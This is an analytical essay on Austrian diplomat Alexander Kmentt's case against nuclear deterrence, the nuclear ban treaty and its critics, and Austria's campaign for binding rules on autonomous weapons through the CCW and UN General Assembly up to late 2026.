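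He then considers what would happen if a state carried out the threat. *The Humanitarian Consequences of Nuclear Weapons underscore the Urgency for Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), his essay for a Hiroshima foundation, describes research on a "limited" nuclear war. Firestorms would send soot high into the atmosphere, temperatures would fall for several years, and food production would suffer worldwide. A state that retaliated could therefore bring disaster on its own people and on countries that had no part in the war. In his 2021 policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, Kmentt asks how this affects the threat's credibility, since an opponent has some reason to doubt a threat that would be close to suicide to carry out.

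Kmentt says that nobody can prove whether deterrence prevents wars, and that success in one crisis would not guarantee success in the next. But deterrence can fail, because people can misjudge a situation and machines can malfunction. He told a conference of doctors in January 2023 that "the price of being wrong if it doesn't work is too high", Gunter reports.

He insists that the system must never fail, since even a small risk becomes a large one if it continues for long enough. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the real yearly figure, and it changes with events.

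This is a strong argument that deterrence is a gamble, but it doesn't show that giving it up would be safer. Without nuclear weapons, large conventional wars might become more likely, and states that had disarmed could race to rebuild their arsenals. Kmentt wants governments to rely on evidence about the consequences of nuclear war rather than on assumptions about deterrence. But we can't tell much from that evidence about how likely such a war is, whether states keep the weapons or give them up.

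Some defenders of deterrence accept much of Kmentt's reasoning. Luebkemeier (2025), writing for the German research institute SWP, agrees that even a minuscule probability of nuclear war carries "a suicidal risk". But he concludes that governments should reduce the risk through arms control, political accommodation and military restraint, while keeping deterrence potent.

Kmentt thinks this approach rules out the most useful measures. For example, states without nuclear weapons want the nuclear powers to take missiles off high alert or promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Nuclear-armed governments tend to reject such steps because the steps could make their nuclear threats less credible. In his view, these governments are trying to make deterrence work better when deterrence is the source of the danger. He is right that strengthening deterrence conflicts with reducing the danger, although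 some measures, such as better communication in a crisis, can serve both aims.

### The critics' case and his replies

On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that joining the treaty was "incompatible with the policy of nuclear deterrence", which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. Kmentt agrees that the treaty and deterrence are incompatible, and the main disagreement is over this conflict. His 2021 brief also answers several more specific objections.

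The most serious criticism is that the treaty undermines the NPT. The State Department said in 2017 that the new treaty would at best be "a distraction" and at worst "deepen political divisions". Kmentt replies that the NPT already obliges its members to pursue disarmament, and that a world without nuclear weapons will need a legal prohibition at some point. The main disagreement is over whether the prohibition should come before disarmament or at the end of it.

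This reply is legally sound, since nothing in the ban treaty releases a state from its NPT obligations. He is less convincing when he points out that the accusation comes from governments with poor disarmament records, because those records may explain why he finds it offensive but do not make it false.

He dismisses the charge of distraction by saying that the nuclear-weapon states were not taking any other disarmament steps. This was too sweeping in February 2021, when the United States and Russia had just extended New START, the treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. He answers the charge of division better. All five nuclear-weapon states had boycotted the first two humanitarian conferences, the working group and the negotiations, so they were partly responsible for the split they complained about.

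Critics also find the treaty weak on verification. Members must keep whatever inspection agreements they already have with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most states have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access than the NPT requires, and Kmentt notes that those joining the ban treaty must keep it in force. But members that haven't accepted the Protocol don't have to. The treaty doesn't lower the existing standard, but its negotiators missed a chance to raise it.

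Verifying the destruction of warheads is a harder problem, and the negotiators left it for later. Kmentt compares the treaty to the Biological Weapons Convention, which everyone regards as valid even though it has no verification provision. The example is awkward for him because the Soviet Union joined that convention and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

Critics also object that the treaty binds only states that don't have nuclear weapons. In 2016 Germany told the UN working group that it was unrealistic to expect effective disarmament "without engaging those States that possess nuclear weapons". Kmentt calls this circular because nuclear-armed states refuse to join on the grounds that the treaty will not eliminate any weapons, and it cannot eliminate any unless they join. He accepts that the treaty cannot remove warheads by itself, but sees it as a legal basis for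 eliminating them, like the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

But Washington and Moscow helped to negotiate both of those bans and later joined them. The landmine treaty is a closer parallel because it changed behaviour without the largest military powers joining, but no government regarded landmines as the ultimate guarantee of its survival. Kmentt has explained how a prohibition might eventually help, but there is little evidence yet that the nuclear ban treaty has changed any nuclear arsenal.

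His weakest reply is to critics who argue that the treaty puts the most pressure on democracies, because their governments have to listen to campaigners and voters, while autocracies can ignore it. Kmentt says that the treaty is directed at the weapons and not at any alliance, that open debate is natural in a democracy, and that progress on human rights and climate change also tends to start in democracies. With this reply he more or less concedes that the pressure is unequal. The climate comparison does not help him much, because a country that cuts its emissions alone still does some good, whereas one that disarms alone may give a hostile neighbour an advantage.

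Finally, opponents say that the world is too dangerous for disarmament. Kmentt answers that some imbalance between states will always exist, so waiting for a safer world provides "excuses in perpetuity". He also points out that many countries in dangerous regions manage without nuclear weapons. These are good reasons not to postpone disarmament indefinitely, but frightened governments may draw a different conclusion. Finland and Sweden both observed the 2022 meeting in Vienna and have since joined NATO.

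### The treaty in late 2026

Kmentt's later work has emphasised the security concerns of the treaty's members. In his 2024 essay, he argues that even a regional nuclear war could harm people in any country, so states without nuclear weapons have as much right as the nuclear powers to treat these weapons as a national security issue. This is a useful answer to those who see the ban as a purely humanitarian cause.

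The treaty's membership has grown slowly, from 66 states at the time of the Vienna meeting to 70 in May 2024 and 75 in November 2026. Another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. More than half the world's states have therefore at least signed, but none of them is nuclear-armed or a NATO member.

In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. One important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the American delegation insisted on language criticising Iran. Iran rejected the wording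 and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

The 2015 conference had broken down over the Middle East, and the 2022 one over Ukraine. The ban treaty was not the immediate cause of any of the three failures, which supports Kmentt's remark that the NPT "has many problems, but the TPNW is not one of them". New START also expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving no binding limits on American and Russian strategic weapons for the first time since 1972.

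The ban treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, a year after Kmentt moved to Geneva. Their declaration rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. They had used similar words in Vienna in 2022.

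Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but again put off creating a trust fund. They had promised to study the fund more than four years earlier, at Kmentt's meeting.

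## How did he come to lead Austria's work on autonomous weapons, and what came of it?

Austria was calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2018, while Kmentt was posted to Brussels. The disarmament department handled the issue, so Kmentt became responsible for it when he took over the department again in 2021. His official biography from the UN Information Service in Geneva contains nothing about autonomous weapons, and the simplest explanation is that he took on the issue as part of the job.

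Kmentt had probably come across autonomous weapons before. CCW members first held informal talks on them in 2014, during his first term as director, and his department would have had to follow the talks. It is unclear how involved he was himself, as he was also organising the Vienna nuclear conference that year. In 2016 the CCW's members set up a group of governmental experts, which has met since 2017.

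By 2021 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles but had not started negotiating rules. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. States disagreed about what this required in practice, and any further step required consensus.

### Taking the issue to New York

Under Kmentt, Austria also raised the subject at the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In October 2022 Austria read out a joint statement on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee. A year later it and ten other countries, including Brazil, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, proposed the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

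Kmentt later explained the reasons at an Asian security meeting, in remarks published as *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026). Many countries do not belong to the CCW or cannot afford to take part in its meetings in Geneva. Only a few are developing these weapons, but all will face the consequences, so he wanted to "democratize" the discussion. The Assembly could also discuss subjects the expert group neglected, such as human rights, and tell the group what other governments expected of it.

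Assembly resolutions cannot oblige a state to join a treaty or stop building a weapon. Each successive resolution called for a little more than the last. The 2023 and 2024 counts in the table come from Kmentt's article *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the 2025 count from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), and the 2026 count from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

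| Year | Main request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The UN secretary-general should collect states' views and report on them | 164 (First Committee) |
| 2024 | States should discuss the report at informal consultations | 166 (full Assembly) |
| 2025 | The CCW should complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 (First Committee) |
| 2026 | The CCW should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 (First Committee) |

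The First Committee votes on a draft in the autumn and the full Assembly votes again weeks later, often with different attendance, so the figures for 2023 and 2024 don't show that support grew.

Kmentt calls the support "consistently very strong", and the vote totals confirm this, with the majority staying about the same size. But the United States, the world's leading military power, voted for the first resolution in 2023 and against the 2026 one, as did Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

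### The Vienna conference and the 2025 consultations

In April 2024 Austria hosted an international conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads". Regional meetings in Costa Rica, the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone had already produced support for regulation. At the conference Alexander Schallenberg, Austria's foreign minister, spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb and later argued for international control of nuclear energy. Kmentt has since repeated Schallenberg's phrase.

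Austria closed the conference with a chair's summary, which other states could endorse. Like the summaries of the nuclear conferences, it was the host's own document and was not binding. According to Kmentt, 40 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, which he saw as a sign of growing support. Forty is less than a quarter of the number of states that voted for that year's resolution. Some governments may not have got round to endorsing the summary, but votes for more discussion were clearly easier to win than endorsements of Austria's conclusions.

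The Arms Control Association gave its 2024 Arms Control Person of the Year award to Schallenberg and the foreign ministry, whose disarmament department Kmentt was running.

The informal consultations followed in New York in May 2025. Kmentt says that they gave the chair of the Geneva expert group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, a wider range of views to draw on. In den Bosch was compiling a "rolling text" of possible rules, which he revised as discussions continued. In September 2025 Brazil made a statement on behalf of 42 states, including Austria, declaring them ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later more than 70 states took that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

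### His case for new rules

Kmentt wants a binding treaty based on the two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use without violating international humanitarian law. They would regulate the rest by limiting where and for how long the weapons may operate, and by requiring users to understand them and be able to predict what they will do.

For example, a ship's defensive gun that fires only at incoming missiles could probably remain legal under such limits. A drone that searches a city for people to attack, using software whose choices its operator cannot predict, would probably be banned.

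Drawing the line between the two tiers is difficult. Kmentt acknowledges that states disagree about how much predictability, understanding and control is enough, and that a small group would prefer no prohibitions at all. He does not propose a threshold himself. This vagueness helps the approach attract support, because a government can endorse it without knowing whether its own weapons would be prohibited.

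Even a good treaty of this kind would not cover some of the risks that worry him. The law of armed conflict applies in war, but police and border guards could also use autonomous weapons, and human rights law restricts their use of force differently. He also objects on ethical grounds to machines that target people. Software trained on biased data could misidentify members of a particular group, and a machine might not spare a wounded soldier. He complained that the November 2024 version of the rolling text did not deal effectively with weapons aimed at people.

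On security, he worries that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be readier to use force, and that opposing systems could escalate a clash faster than people can intervene. He also expects terrorists to acquire the weapons.

These dangers are plausible, but Kmentt gives little evidence of how likely they are. Terrorism is a weaker argument for a two-tier treaty than he suggests, because terrorists won't obey its limits. Export controls and secure stockpiles would do more to stop them, and he accepts that preventing the weapons' spread will take political and technical measures as well as law.

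He blames the slow progress largely on the consensus rule. He writes that a few states favoured the CCW in 2016 because they knew they could use its procedures to block progress. Russia, for example, has held up discussions with procedural objections and refused to let the group's reports express urgency. But he also calls procedural barriers "excuses for political choices". This seems right, and it limits what changing the procedure could achieve. Under majority voting, the other states could adopt a treaty, but Russia could still stay out of it.

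### Geneva and the review conference

In December 2025 Kmentt moved to Geneva, where the CCW meets. Autonomous weapons are only part of his work there. In August 2026, for example, he delivered *Statement by Austria/General Debate* to a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons.

In April 2026 he told the Asian meeting that the CCW's expert group was "close to the finishing line" and that "a few remaining countries" still had concerns. He hoped that the CCW's review conference in November would use the group's text as the basis for negotiations.

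The few remaining countries included the United States and Russia, which both preferred voluntary guidelines to binding rules. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted whether the expert group could agree on anything. The group did agree on a set of elements for a possible instrument, but only after the two governments had weakened the text.

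Austria and six other states then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). They wanted the talks to produce a draft protocol, which is how the CCW adds binding rules on a particular kind of weapon. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the responsible committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

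The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about whether observers, including the European Union, could speak, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. Russia blocked the agenda. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They still needed Russia and the United States to agree.

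Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

- By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not accepted.
- On Friday and overnight, supporters of a treaty gave up the demand for a protocol and accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, a new version proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would bind anyone.
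- Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The experts now have until 2028 to draft the instrument by consensus. Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, considers this result a failure. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, under which the group was to formulate only "elements of an instrument". But states have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and either Russia or the United States can block that decision too.

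As Austria's ambassador in Geneva, Kmentt was presumably responsible for its position at the conference, but his personal part is unclear. Løvold names no Austrian diplomat in his account of the final days, and he doesn't make clear whether Austria supported each concession or only tolerated it.

Austria has not changed course since. On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of its parliament unanimously called for a binding international ban on autonomous weapons without human control over targeting and the use of force, and for rules on all the others. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), a parliamentary press release, also reports that the Greens wanted a national ban as well. Gudrun Kugler of the governing People's Party said there were concerns about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens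 replied that Austria needed a national ban to be credible. He has a point, since Austria is asking other countries to accept a prohibition that it hasn't put into its own law.

### Are rules useful without the main military powers?

Some Western governments share Austria's frustration with the CCW but fear that a treaty made outside it would restrain them but not their rivals. Kmentt answers that they would give up little under the two-tier approach. It would prohibit only weapons beyond human judgement and control, and he doubts that these offer any military advantage. He adds that clear rules would help commanders and manufacturers.

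This argument is convincing for weapons so unpredictable that they endanger their own side, but less so for others. Kmentt himself says armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for their speed, which often comes at the expense of human control. A drone that can choose a target without an operator is also useful when the enemy has jammed its radio link. How much military advantage the rules would take away therefore depends on the threshold, which states have not agreed on.

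He also argues that a government waiting for everyone else is accepting weapons it believes are unlawful. But such a government can already refuse to use them, because international humanitarian law binds it with or without a treaty. A treaty would add an agreed interpretation of that law, making violations easier to identify and harder to excuse. That is a good reason for willing states to go ahead, although a treaty wouldn't protect them from a neighbour that stayed out.

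Recent experience with landmines supports the sceptics. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the landmine convention. Russia never joined it and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. A ban without the main military powers can reduce the use of a weapon for decades, but its members may abandon it when they feel threatened by a state outside it.

The best argument for staying in the CCW is that its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a rule they all accepted would cover the armed forces most likely to use these weapons. The forum has also sometimes worked. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before any army had widely used them, and the main military powers later joined the ban.

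The CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003. States that wanted to ban landmines, and later cluster munitions, found its results inadequate and negotiated their own treaties elsewhere. Kmentt has so far tried to avoid choosing between the CCW and other forums by working in both. He wanted the CCW to negotiate the rules on armed conflict while the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council took up the other risks.

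That was reasonable while agreement in Geneva still looked possible, but the November conference has made it harder to defend. Having the main powers in the talks helps only if they are willing to accept some limits, and two of them have just refused even to promise negotiations. Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could do so through the Assembly, but judging by their conduct so far, neither Russia nor the United States would join the resulting treaty.

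### Compared with the nuclear campaign

Austria used many of the same methods as in the nuclear campaign. It worked with governments from several regions, collected support for a joint statement, held a conference in Vienna and used the General Assembly to get around a deadlocked forum. The Red Cross and campaign groups again pressed for new law. In 2014 Austria had issued its Humanitarian Pledge separately from the chair's summary, but in 2024 states could endorse the summary itself.

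In 2016 supporters of a nuclear ban used their majority in the UN General Assembly to start negotiations without the nuclear powers. The campaign on autonomous weapons has instead used the Assembly to ask for reports and consultations, and to send the question back to the CCW. One likely reason is that the main military powers had boycotted most of the nuclear process but were taking part in the CCW, so Austria had more to lose by going ahead without them.

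Autonomous weapons also differ from nuclear weapons in how many states could acquire them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest could join the TPNW without giving up any of their own. In his April 2026 remarks, Kmentt pointed out that autonomous weapons are not weapons of mass destruction and that manufacturers will sell them relatively cheaply. Many of the states that voted for the resolutions could therefore buy or build them.

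An autonomous weapons treaty without the great powers could have more direct effect than the TPNW, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, because the new treaty would limit what its own members do. Joining would also require more of them, so some states may be less willing to sign a treaty than to vote for a resolution.

When Austria argued against nuclear weapons, it could draw on survivors and decades of research. Autonomous weapons are still being developed, and apart from early examples in Ukraine and Gaza, the case against them rests mainly on predictions. But governments can still set limits before their armed forces come to depend on these weapons. Kmentt sees this as the lesson of the "Oppenheimer moment", when scientists called for controls on nuclear weapons after 1945 but Cold War politics prevailed and an arms race followed.

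The comparison helps less with enforcing such limits. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure and track. A software update could make an ordinary drone autonomous, and an inspector could not tell by looking at the drone whether a person still approves each attack. In his 2025 article, Kmentt does not propose a way to check whether states are following the rules.
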